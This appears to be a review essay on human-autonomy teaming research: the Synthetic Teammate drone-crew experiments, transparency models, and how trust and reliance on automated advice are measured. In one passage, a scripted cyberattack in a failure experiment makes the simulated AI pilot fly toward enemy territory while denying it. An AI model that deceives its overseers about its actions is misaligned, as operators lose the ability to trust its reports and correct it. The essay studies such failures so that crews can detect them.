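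Command also differs less from meaningful human control than one might expect from the new name. Hepworth and colleagues' own definition of control does not require steering by hand. Under both approaches, a human sets limits, receives reports and can intervene. The approaches differ when the link fails, because under command the machine can continue acting on the commander's intent, while under control it would normally stop or fall back on a safe action.

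The permission to continue might be harmless for the drone at the bridge. If it flies 50 metres outside its box to get a better picture, the main risk is losing the drone. But an armed drone that treated the edge of its target area as flexible would be making a decision the commander had deliberately withheld. A sensible order would therefore specify which limits the machine may relax when it loses contact, such as time or route, and which it may not, such as where and against whom it may use force.

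## Laboratory crews with an artificial pilot

The software that flies the simulated reconnaissance drone came from the Synthetic Teammate project, still one of the most complete attempts to make a machine a working member of a crew and measure the result. From 2011 to 2016, Cooke and colleagues prepared for the software pilot and then tested it with human crewmates in a laboratory in Mesa, Arizona. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work.

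The pilot predates modern language models. It runs on if-then rules rather than patterns learned from large amounts of text. The rules draw on separate modules for vision, memory, movement and the current goal. One component interprets incoming messages, another composes replies, a third flies the aircraft, and a fourth keeps track of the situation for the other three. The Air Force Research Laboratory chose this design partly because it predicts human performance well on many small mental tasks, so building the pilot was also an experiment in modelling how a person does the job.

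### The task and the coordination score

A normal mission has 11 or 12 targets. They lie inside restricted zones, which the drone has to enter and leave at set points. To photograph a target, the crew should go through three steps in order:

- **Information.** The navigator tells the pilot the next waypoint, whether it is a target, and any limits on speed and altitude.
- **Negotiation.** The photographer and the pilot settle on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera and respect those limits.
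- **Feedback.** The photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good, and the crew moves on or tries again.

Cooke and colleagues turn the timing of these steps into a coordination score. If *I*, *N* and *F* are the times of information, negotiation and feedback for one target, the score is

*κ = (F − I) / (F − N)*

Suppose the navigator sends the waypoint at 0 seconds, the photographer and pilot negotiate at 60 seconds, and the photographer reports a good picture at 100 seconds. The score is 100/40 = 2.5. If the navigator instead sent the waypoint at 80 seconds, after the negotiation, the score would be 20/40 = 0.5. Any score below 1 means the first two steps happened in the wrong order.

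A higher score is not always better. Negotiating at 95 seconds instead of 60 would raise it to 100/5 = 20, even though the crew had waited until the last moment. The score measures the relative timing of a crew's steps, not their speed, so a crew that took twice as long over every step would still get 2.5. The researchers are often more interested in how steady that timing is from target to target.

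Cooke and colleagues first used the coordination score to check the effect of typed chat, which they had adopted partly because the software could handle text better than speech. Twenty all-human crews flew the missions, half communicating by voice and half by chat. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a chat message. The chat crews had lower and steadier coordination scores, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a different way of coordinating rather than a worse one. Mission scores did not differ reliably between the two groups, but crews with shorter delays tended to do better.

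### The main experiment

The main experiment compared three groups of ten crews. One group flew with the software pilot (the synthetic crews), one with a novice human pilot, and one with an experimenter who knew the task and followed a script for giving and requesting information at the right moment. University students filled the other seats, and each crew flew five 40-minute missions in a single seven-hour session.

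| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target efficiency (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

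The expert crews did best on every measure. At the mission level, the synthetic crews scored 44 points higher than the novice crews, but the difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.178). Working back from the p-value, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22 points worse than the novice crews to 111 points better. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), the journal report of the experiment, concludes that the synthetic crews performed as well as the novice crews at the mission level. This is a little too strong, because with ten crews in each group the experiment couldn't establish that the two were equal.

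The mission scores also leave out some of the software's failures. In four of the 50 synthetic missions, the pilot stopped interacting with its crewmates even though they wrote to it clearly and on time. The researchers treated these four scores as missing and estimated them from the rest of the data. That is reasonable for studying how a crew works with a functioning pilot, but a commander deciding whether to use the pilot would want those missions counted as failures.

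The pilot's own score deducts points for alarms, warnings, visiting waypoints out of order and straying off course. In 120 test runs with simple programs as its crewmates, the software averaged 889, better than the expert humans in the experiment. With human crewmates it averaged only 608, and its results varied about three times as much as the novice pilots' did. Its rules for flying the aircraft were presumably no worse in those runs, so most of the loss probably came from dealing with people. This is the project's clearest evidence that a machine capable of doing its own job well can do it badly with human crewmates.

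The expert crews' performance improved, the novice crews showed no reliable change and the synthetic crews got worse between the first mission and the fifth, but these changes did not differ significantly across the three groups. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, also describe the fifth mission as harder, with 20 targets, which may explain some of the synthetic crews' decline.

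### Why the measures disagree

The synthetic crews had a slightly higher average mission score than the novice crews but were reliably worse on target efficiency. Both can be true because the measures cover different parts of the mission. Target efficiency starts at 1,000 points for each target and drops by one point for every second the drone spends inside the target's radius and by 200 points for a missed photograph. The mission score covers the whole 40 minutes and depends most on the rate of good photographs.

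For example, suppose one crew spends 60 seconds at each target and 240 seconds getting to the next, while another spends 120 seconds at each target and 180 seconds in between. Both need 300 seconds per target, so both photograph eight targets in a mission. Their photograph rates are the same, but the first crew's target efficiency is 940 and the second's is 880.

It is unclear whether the synthetic crews made up time this way, because Cooke and colleagues do not report the parts of the mission score separately for each group. The software pilot's poor individual score makes the crews' overall result more puzzling. Target efficiency measures teamwork better because it covers the period when all three members need one another, but the mission score is closer to what a commander would care about.

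### What pushing and pulling looked like

Two experimenters tagged the crews' messages by type. In the laboratory's coding scheme, status updates, suggestions and planning ahead count as pushing information, while questions about someone's status and repeated requests count as pulling it.

Synthetic crews sent the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often, but they also made fewer inquiries than the all-human crews. They made about 5.5 inquiries in the first mission and 5.8 in the last, while novice crews' inquiries fell from 14.2 to 7.4 and expert crews' from 17.9 to 12.7. These published counts support a narrower claim than Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic crews pulled information (asked for it) more than they pushed it (sent it unasked). Demir, McNeese and Cooke acknowledge in their 2019 summary that the all-human crews did more of both. It seems more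 accurate to describe the synthetic crews as quiet, with little sign that their members were learning to anticipate one another.

Some of that quiet may come from the researchers' instructions, which gave the navigator and photographer written examples of how to address the pilot. The navigator's sample message used five short sentences to give a waypoint's name, type, speed limits and radius, and to say that it had no altitude limit. The guide warned against abbreviations, since "A" might mean altitude or airspeed, and against misspelling the waypoint H-area as "haere", which the pilot might confuse with "here". It also advised putting everything in one message, because a request from the photographer could otherwise arrive halfway through and the pilot might apply it to the wrong waypoint.

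Cooke and colleagues used these templates to study teamwork despite the pilot's limited language comprehension. Communication in the novice crews developed naturally, so the synthetic crews differed from them in how people had to write as well as in the pilot. An instruction to combine messages would reduce the number of messages with any pilot.

In the expert crews, the pilot changed how the whole crew communicated. Only the pilot followed the script, yet status updates and teamwork ratings rose across the crew. These crews also coped better with surprises, such as a new target appearing mid-mission. Their odds of success were about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the synthetic crews. The researchers call this influence entrainment, in which one member's timing and habits spread to the others. It fits interactive team cognition, the view that a team's thinking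 lies in its communication, though the experts also knew the task better than the novices did.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke argue that good crews are neither too rigid nor too erratic. They recorded who sent messages each minute and calculated how much the pattern repeated. In their examples, a synthetic crew scored 52%, a novice crew 34% and an expert crew 47%. They call the synthetic crews rigid, the novice crews unstable and the expert crews "metastable", meaning somewhere in between. But the gap between the synthetic and expert crews is small, and the synthetic crew's high score partly reflects periods when nobody was writing. In a later experiment, they describe a successful crew as more rigid than an unsuccessful one, although the successful crew scored lower (48% against 54%). The idea is plausible, but these examples support it only weakly.

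### Crews who were told the pilot was a machine

Before the software pilot was ready, Cooke and colleagues tested how much crews' behavior changes when they believe a crewmate is a machine. Twenty crews of three each flew five missions, always with a human participant as pilot. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in half the crews that the pilot was synthetic, and those in the other half that the pilot was a person working elsewhere.

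Crews who believed their pilot was synthetic had nearly the same average mission scores as the other crews, but they liked the pilot more and reported less workload by the last mission. They also made 696 suggestions, compared with 511 by the other crews, although the average difference was not statistically significant. Cooke and colleagues saw the suggestions as a sign that people want to control automation. In their 2019 summary, Demir, McNeese and Cooke describe the same behaviour as assisting the pilot. Either explanation could account for the counts.

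In an early, more pessimistic report, *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, Cooke and Myers (2013) wrote that crews appeared to ignore the supposed machine and address it tersely. The full data give these preliminary observations little support, since crews exchanged about the same number of messages whether they thought the pilot was a machine or a human. But Demir, McNeese and Cooke also report that crews who thought the pilot was human planned more and processed targets more efficiently. If so, believing that a crewmate is a machine may hurt a crew's performance even when the crewmate uses normal human language.

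There are two reasons for caution. When the researchers later asked the navigators and photographers in the "synthetic" group whether they had at any time suspected that the pilot was human, 90% said yes. The question was leading, so the true figure is unknown, but the deception may have been weak. Accounts of the procedure also differ. According to the project's final report, the pilot was out of sight in both groups, but the 2019 summary says that the comparison crews saw one another when they signed their consent forms. If so, they had the added advantage of having met their pilot.

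*What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* used the same sort of deception with 46 all-human teams in a different simulated task. In interviews afterward, participants described teamwork differently depending on whether they believed they had machine teammates.

### When the pilot fails

In the follow-up experiments on failures, an experimenter replaced the software and imitated its limited vocabulary, while participants were told that they were working with a synthetic agent. This approach, called a Wizard of Oz design, let researchers make the pilot fail in the same way for every crew, which would have been difficult with real software. These experiments therefore measure how people respond to scripted machine-like behaviour, and they depend on participants believing that the pilot is synthetic.

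McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, put 22 student crews through ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. They used three kinds of failure:

- **Automation failures** removed flight information from a display. The crew had 400 seconds to pass the missing details around and take a good photograph.
- **Autonomy failures** affected the pilot, which misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. Its crewmates had to keep sending the correct information.
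- **A cyberattack** near the end of the last mission made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying that it was going there. To pass, someone had to notice and alert an intelligence contact.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke summarise 20 crews from what appears to be the same experiment. As the missions went on, crews overcame more automation failures, such as a broken display, which is a technical problem with a fairly clear solution. They overcame fewer autonomy failures, in which the artificial pilot was wrong, although the later failures may simply have been harder. In one unsuccessful crew, the navigator sent nothing during an autonomy failure. Crews also did poorly against the cyberattack.

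Trust in the pilot fell between the fourth and tenth missions in low-, medium- and high-performing crews, and was lowest in the low-performing crews. The journal version, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), concludes that trust is important for team performance. However, the experiment did not manipulate trust, so poor results may have reduced trust rather than the other way round. The decline is also not necessarily bad. An operator with calibrated trust should have trusted the pilot less by the end, because it had repeatedly misunderstood its crewmates and then gave false reports of where it was going.

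When technology fails, good crews may need to pull information as well as push it. *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* compares high-, medium- and low-performing crews in a similar experiment. The best crews adapted their communication more closely to the complexity of each failure, and requests for information were particularly important to success. In routine work, a question often means that somebody failed to send something on time. After a failure, crew members may not know what information their crewmates lack, and asking is the quickest way to find out.

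### Whether training helps

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tried to reproduce the expert pilots' influence with a single practice mission. Each of the thirty crews received one of three kinds of training, then flew five missions in which the researchers introduced failures. An experimenter again posed as the synthetic pilot.

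In coordination training, the pilot waited 20 seconds before sending or requesting key information, instead of the usual 60. The slides for this group showed participants what information their crewmates could see. In trust calibration training, the slides described the pilot as still in development and prone to mistakes. During practice, the pilot responded late, and a researcher told the crew to send the message again. The third group learned only the basic task.

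Coordination training improved crews' chances of overcoming autonomy failures but made no difference to automation failures. Johnson and colleagues had expected it to help with automation failures, and had expected calibration training to help with autonomy failures, which it did not. A plausible explanation is that crews with coordination training had practised sending the pilot information promptly, which most of the autonomy failures required. To work around a broken display, they had to use unusual routes they had not practised, such as passing a message through a third person. These crews also handled targets more efficiently than those with basic training, though not reliably more efficiently than those with calibration training.

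Calibration training affected crews' stated trust in the artificial pilot more than their behavior. Crews with this training gave steady answers to a single question about whether they trusted the pilot, while the other groups' answers fell. Scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence did not differ reliably, and the crews overcame no more failures than those with basic training. The experiment's design gave better-calibrated trust little chance to help, because only the pilot could steer and a crew that correctly distrusted it could not take over.

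The researchers also used an anticipation ratio, the number of pushes divided by the number of pulls. Coordination training raised this ratio, but it can also rise because people stop asking questions. In the main experiment, the synthetic crews sent about 15 status updates and made fewer than six inquiries, so on those two counts alone they would look at least as good as most of the all-human crews. The ratio is therefore safer to use alongside a performance measure. Johnson, Demir and colleagues used both in *Training and Verbal Communications in Human Autonomy Teaming*, but the extra pushing appeared to diminish over time, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

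### Changing the mix of people and machines

The drone crews always had one artificial pilot and two people. In *Who/What is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) varied the number of AI teammates, using a civilian emergency simulation. Three players, in charge of the police, fire and hazardous-materials services, sent vehicles to incidents around a fictional city. The researchers recruited 60 participants online and compared ten teams of each kind: three people, two people and one AI, one person and two AIs, and three AIs.

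The all-AI teams scored highest, the mixed teams second and the all-human teams lowest. This comes close to the three-way comparison that the drone experiments lack, and it reflects poorly on teaming because adding people to the machines made the results worse. People in mixed teams also rated their shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams did, and that rating did not predict performance.

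The task suited the AI players because it mostly involved sending the right vehicles to known types of incident before time ran out. The AI players could not use the chat, so the mixed teams had little opportunity to benefit from discussion. The experiment shows that operators' sense of working well together is a poor substitute for measuring the result, but it does not show that people make every such team perform worse.

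### Language models as crew members

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the drone-crew experiment with a language model as pilot. The closest work is on getting language models to control aircraft. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a language model converts an operator's plain-English commands into structured instructions for existing autopilot software. The system coordinates several drones under human supervision. *The Large Language Model Pilot* (2025) puts a language model in the decision loop of an agent in a flight simulation, following an earlier study in which a model acted as incident commander at a wildfire. Neither paper compares crews with a language-model pilot to crews with a human pilot.

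A current language model would probably make the chat templates unnecessary, because it could interpret "R=5" or a misspelled waypoint from context. That would remove one of the main weaknesses of the original experiment and perhaps reduce the software pilot's disadvantage.

A pilot that understands ordinary English would not necessarily make the crew good. The novice human pilots understood it, yet their crews scored 149 points below the expert crews and had the same teamwork ratings as crews with the synthetic pilot. The expert pilots also knew when to ask for information and when to give it. A useful repeat of the experiment would compare a language-model pilot that has a coordination script like the experts' with one that doesn't, to see how much of the gap comes from timing.

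### What student crews can show about military ones

Almost all the people in these drone crews were students or came from the area around one university. They usually didn't know one another, were paid $10 an hour, and learned the job in a couple of hours. But the main experiment compared similar people working with different kinds of pilot, so the large gap between the expert crews and the others is good evidence that the pilot mattered. Late information would probably hurt a military crew too, because its members also depend on one another's information.

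The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to military crews. The synthetic crews did as well as all-human crews whose pilots had started the task that morning. A trained military pilot would probably perform more like the expert, whose crews beat the synthetic ones by about 100 points. Training might also change how people cope with the software. Experienced crews have procedures for checking a doubtful message, which could help them catch the software pilot's mistakes. But they are also used to abbreviated language, which the software pilot handled badly, and to crewmates who volunteer information.

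The findings about trust are the hardest to apply to military operations. Students who trusted the artificial pilot too much lost some points in a simulation, and those who didn't trust it enough had no other way to fly the drone. A military operator may be able to take control or abandon the mission, and may have to justify that choice to a commander.

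## Laboratory tests of autonomy level, transparency and reliance

The students who flew with the artificial pilot could not take over the controls, so their results can't show when people overrule a machine. Other laboratory tests let people do so. In most of these, one person supervises several simulated vehicles on a screen and accepts or rejects what the software proposes. The experimenters change how much the software decides, how much it explains, how often it is wrong, or what it looks like.

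### How much the machine decides

*Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Summer Rebensky and four colleagues, describes a target identification experiment in which each participant supervised four drones searching desert routes for soldiers, then chose a route free of enemies for a supply convoy. Each participant flew four five-minute missions, one at each level of autonomy. The drones found soldiers at every level, but the labelling differed. At the manual level, the participant chose the label; at the advice level, the drones suggested one; at the consent level, they filled one in for the participant to confirm or change; and at the veto level, they confirmed it themselves, though the participant could correct it later.

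Forty-nine people finished the experiment, and the researchers analysed data from 41 of them. The average age was 24, and more than half had never used a drone. The researchers excluded two people for limited English and six as outliers, either in how much they trusted the drones or in how many photographs they took by hand, which the researchers treated as a sign of distrust. Excluding the six outliers is unfortunate because the experiment was partly meant to measure trust, and commanders may most need to know about people with extreme trust or distrust.

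| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants identified more targets, and reported less workload and stress, under consent and veto than under manual and advice. The differences between manual and advice, and between consent and veto, were not reliable. The gap between advice and consent is a little surprising, because the drones gave the same information under both. The main difference was that participants had to pick the label from a menu under advice, whereas it was already selected under consent. The wording also changed, from what a drone "thinks" to what it "marked". Much of the benefit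 of more autonomy here may therefore have come from reducing the number of clicks.

In every mission the drones missed two soldiers, and in every condition except manual they also mislabelled two others. Participants left more of the wrong labels uncorrected as autonomy increased, and the most under veto. Under veto they also found fewer of the soldiers the drones had missed than in any other condition, including manual. Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent for this kind of mission because it reduces workload and keeps the person involved. The evidence for preferring consent to veto is thin, although the recommendation seems reasonable. The two conditions did not differ reliably on the main measures, the researchers report no significance test for the uncorrected errors, and the difference between one wrong route and two is too small to count as evidence.

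Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the conditions (p = 0.26). Participants took the most photographs by hand in the advice condition. The researchers interpret this as distrust, but participants could equally have had time to spare and used it to supervise well.

The experiment had no machine-alone condition, but the planted errors allow an estimate of how the drones would have done unsupervised. The paper gives the number of targets in a mission as 24 in one place and 26 in another. With two targets missed and two mislabelled, the drones would have got 20 of 24 or 22 of 26 right (83% or 85%). Participants in the manual condition, who already had the drones' help in finding soldiers, did about as well. In the consent and veto conditions, people and drones together did four to six percentage points better, or roughly one more target per mission. On this rough comparison, they seem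 to have outperformed both the unsupervised drones and the participants in the manual condition, which is uncommon in this literature.

### The three-level transparency model

Operators may miss a machine's mistakes because they can't see what lies behind its output. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model for the US Army of what an interface should show. It has three levels:

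- **Level 1:** what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** why it is doing it, including its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain it is about this.

For example, a supply robot that leaves a track could show its new route (level 1), explain that it is avoiding soft ground (level 2), and predict that it will arrive ten minutes late, with low confidence because its map is old (level 3). These transparency levels are separate from the ten-point scale of autonomy, so a robot at any point on that scale could show all of this information or none of it.

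Chen and colleagues adapted the transparency model's levels from human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean, and project what will happen next. Each stage in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but the transparency levels can be used separately, so an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

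The model does not predict that transparency will increase trust. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that people should trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. Later experimenters have often reported higher trust as a benefit of transparency, but this is justified only if people previously trusted the agent too little.

The model does predict better reliance. Accepting correct advice is proper use, and rejecting it is disuse. Accepting wrong advice is misuse, and rejecting it is what Chen and colleagues call proper disuse. They also include the case where an operator rightly rejects the advice but then makes a different mistake.

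### Why accuracy alone does not reveal calibrated trust

Suppose an agent labels 100 vehicles as friendly or enemy and gets 80 right. Because there are only two possible labels, an operator who rejects the agent's label is choosing the other one. Operator A accepts 95% of the right labels and rejects 25% of the wrong ones. Operator B accepts 85% of the right labels and rejects 60% of the wrong ones.

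| Outcome | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right label accepted | 76 | 68 |
| Right label rejected (disuse) | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong label accepted (misuse) | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong label rejected | 5 | 12 |
| **Correct decisions** | **81** | **80** |

The two operators are about equally accurate, and neither does noticeably better than the agent alone, which gets 80 of the 100 labels right. Operator A accepts 91 of the labels and misses 15 of the agent's 20 mistakes. Operator B misses only 8 but also rejects some correct labels. If the agent's mistakes were friendly vehicles labelled as enemies, Operator A would leave seven more of them wrongly labelled than Operator B would.

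Signal detection theory, which Chen and colleagues also use to classify these outcomes, has a measure of how well someone tells right advice from wrong:

*d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)*

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepted advice at random would score zero. Operator A scores 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97, and Operator B scores 1.04 − (−0.25) = 1.29. So Operator B is better at telling good advice from bad, despite getting one fewer decision right.

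The accuracy scores are close only because the agent is right 80% of the time. If its reliability fell to 60% and the operators kept their habits, Operator A would get 57 + 10 = 67 right and Operator B 51 + 24 = 75. At 90%, Operator A would lead by 88 to 82.5. The two are equal when the agent is right about 78% of the time. An experiment that uses a single level of reliability can therefore favour whichever habit suits that level.

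Experimenters have to report the acceptance of right advice and the rejection of wrong advice separately to find out whether people know which cases to doubt. Calibrated trust is useful when people know this, but comparing how often they accept advice with how often it is right doesn't show whether they do. An operator who accepted 80% of this agent's labels at random would match its reliability but get only 68 of 100 cases right, 64 by accepting right labels and 4 by rejecting wrong ones.

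### Explaining plans for several vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, did record both. College students defended a simulated base with uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans and ranked them. The students completed eight missions with basic information about the plans, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with its predictions and uncertainty added as well.

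The agent's preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Participants received alerts that pointed to the better plan, so they could catch the mistake. Accepting every recommendation would have produced a score of only 62.5%. Rebensky and colleagues cite research suggesting that people stop using automation that is right less than about 70% of the time.

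*Humans and Autonomy*, a review of the US Army's research (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), reports that misuse and disuse both fell when the agent showed its reasoning. Performance and trust were highest with the fullest display. Although participants had more to read, they took no longer to decide and reported no higher workload.

Mercado and colleagues had added predictions and uncertainty to the display at the same time, so they could not tell which had helped. A follow-up experiment separated the two, and Barnes and colleagues report that showing uncertainty improved performance, mainly because participants rejected more of the wrong plans. Workload stayed the same, but this time participants took longer to decide as the display showed more information. A tactical operator may not have that extra time.

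Accounts of the follow-up's effect on trust differ. Barnes and colleagues found no significant improvement on the trust scales when the agent showed uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later review of the same research programme, reports that participants had more trust in the agent's ability to analyse information when it showed more information. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may reduce both trust and usability. The reviews may be describing different trust questions. A small drop in trust would not be a concern if participants rejected more bad plans.

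The 2018 review also covers an experiment that is closer to target identification. When an automated classifier showed participants how accurate and how uncertain its sensors were, they classified more targets correctly and trusted the system more, but they decided more slowly and reported more workload. So Mercado's finding that transparency does not increase decision time or workload does not hold in general.

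### Squad robots and convoys

Displays for a simulated squad robot were also based on the same three levels. The robot is a mechanical mule that carries supplies and decides for itself when to move, reroute or take cover. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats and kept track of the robot through its display. Each participant used four versions of the display, which showed progressively more information.

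When the display included predictions, participants better understood the robot's reasons for acting and better anticipated what it would do next. They also trusted it more, and their workload did not change. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. The display had a modest effect on understanding, explaining about 6% of the variation in scores. The experimenters did not measure decisions to accept or reject the robot's actions, so the results do not show whether participants relied on it more appropriately.

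Information about uncertainty helped in the planning experiment but not here, perhaps because people choosing between two plans can act on knowing that one is uncertain, while people who only monitor a robot have less use for that information.

Wright (2016) tested whether explanations reduce complacency, the tendency to accept advice without checking it. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles with help from RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes. In an earlier RoboLeader experiment, people became complacent when the agent had a lot of autonomy. Wright randomly assigned participants to receive one of three kinds of message. The first only announced a recommended change, the second added a reason such as "dense fog ahead", and the third also gave the age of the information, for example one hour.

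In the first of two experiments, participants knew little about the alternative route. Those who received only a reason chose better routes and were less complacent than those who received none, with no increase in workload. Those who also received the age of the information did about as badly as those who received no reason. The extra detail was ambiguous, since an hour-old fog report might no longer be true, and participants seem to have responded by going along with the agent. Both of the worse groups also reported *more* trust in RoboLeader than the group that did best, so choosing a display by trust ratings alone would have meant choosing a worse one.

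In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and explanations no longer helped. People who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse with them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* concludes that the amount of explanation should depend on the operator and what they already know. That may be right, but it would be hard to apply in a squad, where what each member knows changes from hour to hour.

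### Later tests of transparency

In an early count, the Australian defence research agency DST Group found only five studies that had varied the level of transparency, and Chen co-authored at least three of them. Larger experiments by researchers outside Chen's group have since mostly supported the general finding, but their results on uncertainty differ from those of the earlier work.

Several of these laboratory tests come from the University of Western Australia, where participants choose between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of a "Recommender" that is sometimes wrong. In the 2023 experiment *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 students and local residents each completed 120 missions. The researchers varied the Recommender's transparency and how often it was right. With high transparency, participants made correct decisions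 faster and reported less workload. Their trust depended on the Recommender's reliability rather than its transparency, as it should if trust is well calibrated.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested 131 students on 200 missions each, half with low transparency and half with high. About half of the students also saw how confident the Recommender was in its advice. High transparency made their use of the advice more accurate, but the confidence information did not.

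Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found much the same in a simplified ship-collision task. When participants were told beforehand which features of the situation the decision aid used, they followed its advice more and performed better. Showing a confidence estimate beside each recommendation had no benefit. Participants followed the aid less on difficult problems, where it was less reliable.

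Both results probably occurred because a confidence figure gives operators a reason for doubt but no indication of what to check. If a drone reports 70% confidence that a shape is an armoured vehicle, the operator still has to guess why it might be wrong, whereas a report that trees hide half the shape lets the operator look from another angle. The base-defence experiments may have found a benefit from uncertainty information because participants also had alerts to compare it with.

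There does not seem to be a recent meta-analysis of the benefit of transparency limited to military tasks. The best available figure is an effect of *d* = 0.43 on the accuracy of automation use, a little under half a standard deviation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 study of whether people should be able to choose how much information they see, took this figure from the same group's earlier experiments to decide how many students to recruit. A benefit of that size would be useful but modest.

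The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports one study in which more transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections, and a similar study in which people gave more correct responses to proposed plans. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports two simulator experiments in which licensed nuclear power plant crews performed better when the automation was transparent. That automation ran individual components of the plant, which is much simpler than proposing a plan for several vehicles.

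### Rank, appearance and blame

People's reliance on a machine may also depend on factors unrelated to the quality of its advice. Gall and Stanton (2024) studied two such factors, rank and human likeness, in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*. Thirty-one adults recruited through Facebook played a simple air-traffic game in which they had 40 seconds to guide drones or passenger jets past a danger zone, using routes recommended by an AI teammate. Every participant had a rank of two stars, while the teammate had one, two or three. The teammate was either a human-looking character with a recorded voice or a silent machine. All versions made mistakes at the same rate.

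Gall and Stanton counted accepting a recommendation as trust, and rejecting it, ignoring it or steering an aircraft oneself as a lack of trust. By this measure, participants showed trust in 1,688 of 8,195 cases, or about one in five. The odds of acceptance were 1.56 times as high for one-star teammates as for three-star ones, and about a third lower for machine-like teammates than for human-like ones. On a seven-point scale, participants blamed three-star human-like teammates 0.62 points more than one-star human-like ones, and 0.92 points more on hard missions.

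It would be risky to give military machines a junior rank on this evidence. After each mission, participants rated whether the teammate was a leader or a follower, and their answers were almost identical for every rank. They may not have registered the stars at all, and Gall and Stanton advise caution about the findings on rank. The characters were also off the screen while participants made their decisions. The analysis appears to treat the 8,195 cases as independent, although they came from only 31 people, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

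The example of Operators A and B shows another problem with the measure of trust. The measure counts accepting bad advice as trust and rejecting it as a lack of trust, so more "trust" could mean worse reliance. Participants who ignored a recommendation may also have been busy rather than distrustful, since hard missions had up to eight aircraft.

The paper also concludes that people accepted more of the blame when their teammate was human-like and of low rank. But participants reported only how much they blamed the teammate. Someone who blamed the teammate less might have blamed themselves more, or might have blamed the difficulty of the mission. This matters to armed forces because an operator who doesn't blame the machine has not necessarily accepted responsibility.

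### A civilian search with a robot navigator

Spenceley and Mehta (2026), in *When robots reshape teams*, studied civilian search and rescue. Pairs of participants, mostly in their twenties, searched a virtual building for victims. One played the mission commander, who led the search, and the other played a safety officer, who watched for dangerous gas. A navigator gave directions when asked. In some trials the navigator was a researcher posing as another participant, and in others it was a robot that a researcher secretly controlled. The researchers kept the navigator's advice the same in both.

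The mission commanders trusted the robot less than the human navigator (p = 0.01). The safety officers, who interacted less with the navigator, showed no reliable difference in trust. Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human and 4.21 with the robot. This difference was not reliable either (p = 0.18), but that doesn't establish that the two kinds of team performed equally well. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the test result, runs from about 0.3 fewer victims with the human navigator to about 1.3 more. With only 21 or 22 teams (the paper gives both numbers), a loss of one victim in five with the robot would have been hard to rule out.

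The commanders' trust differed between the two conditions even though the advice was the same, so it was poorly calibrated in at least one of them. This may have slowed the teams. Teams with the robot stood still for an average of 6.2 seconds while discussing what to do next, compared with 1.0 second for teams with the human. That is a small loss in a three-minute search, and the time varied a lot between teams.

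Spenceley and Mehta also recorded participants' brain activity and found slightly greater synchrony between the two people when the navigator was a robot. They conclude that adding a robot fundamentally changes a team, but the differences were tiny, such as 0.382 against 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some are probably due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for testing many electrodes and frequency bands. The trust ratings are stronger evidence, though some participants may have guessed that a person was controlling the robot.

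### What simulators leave out

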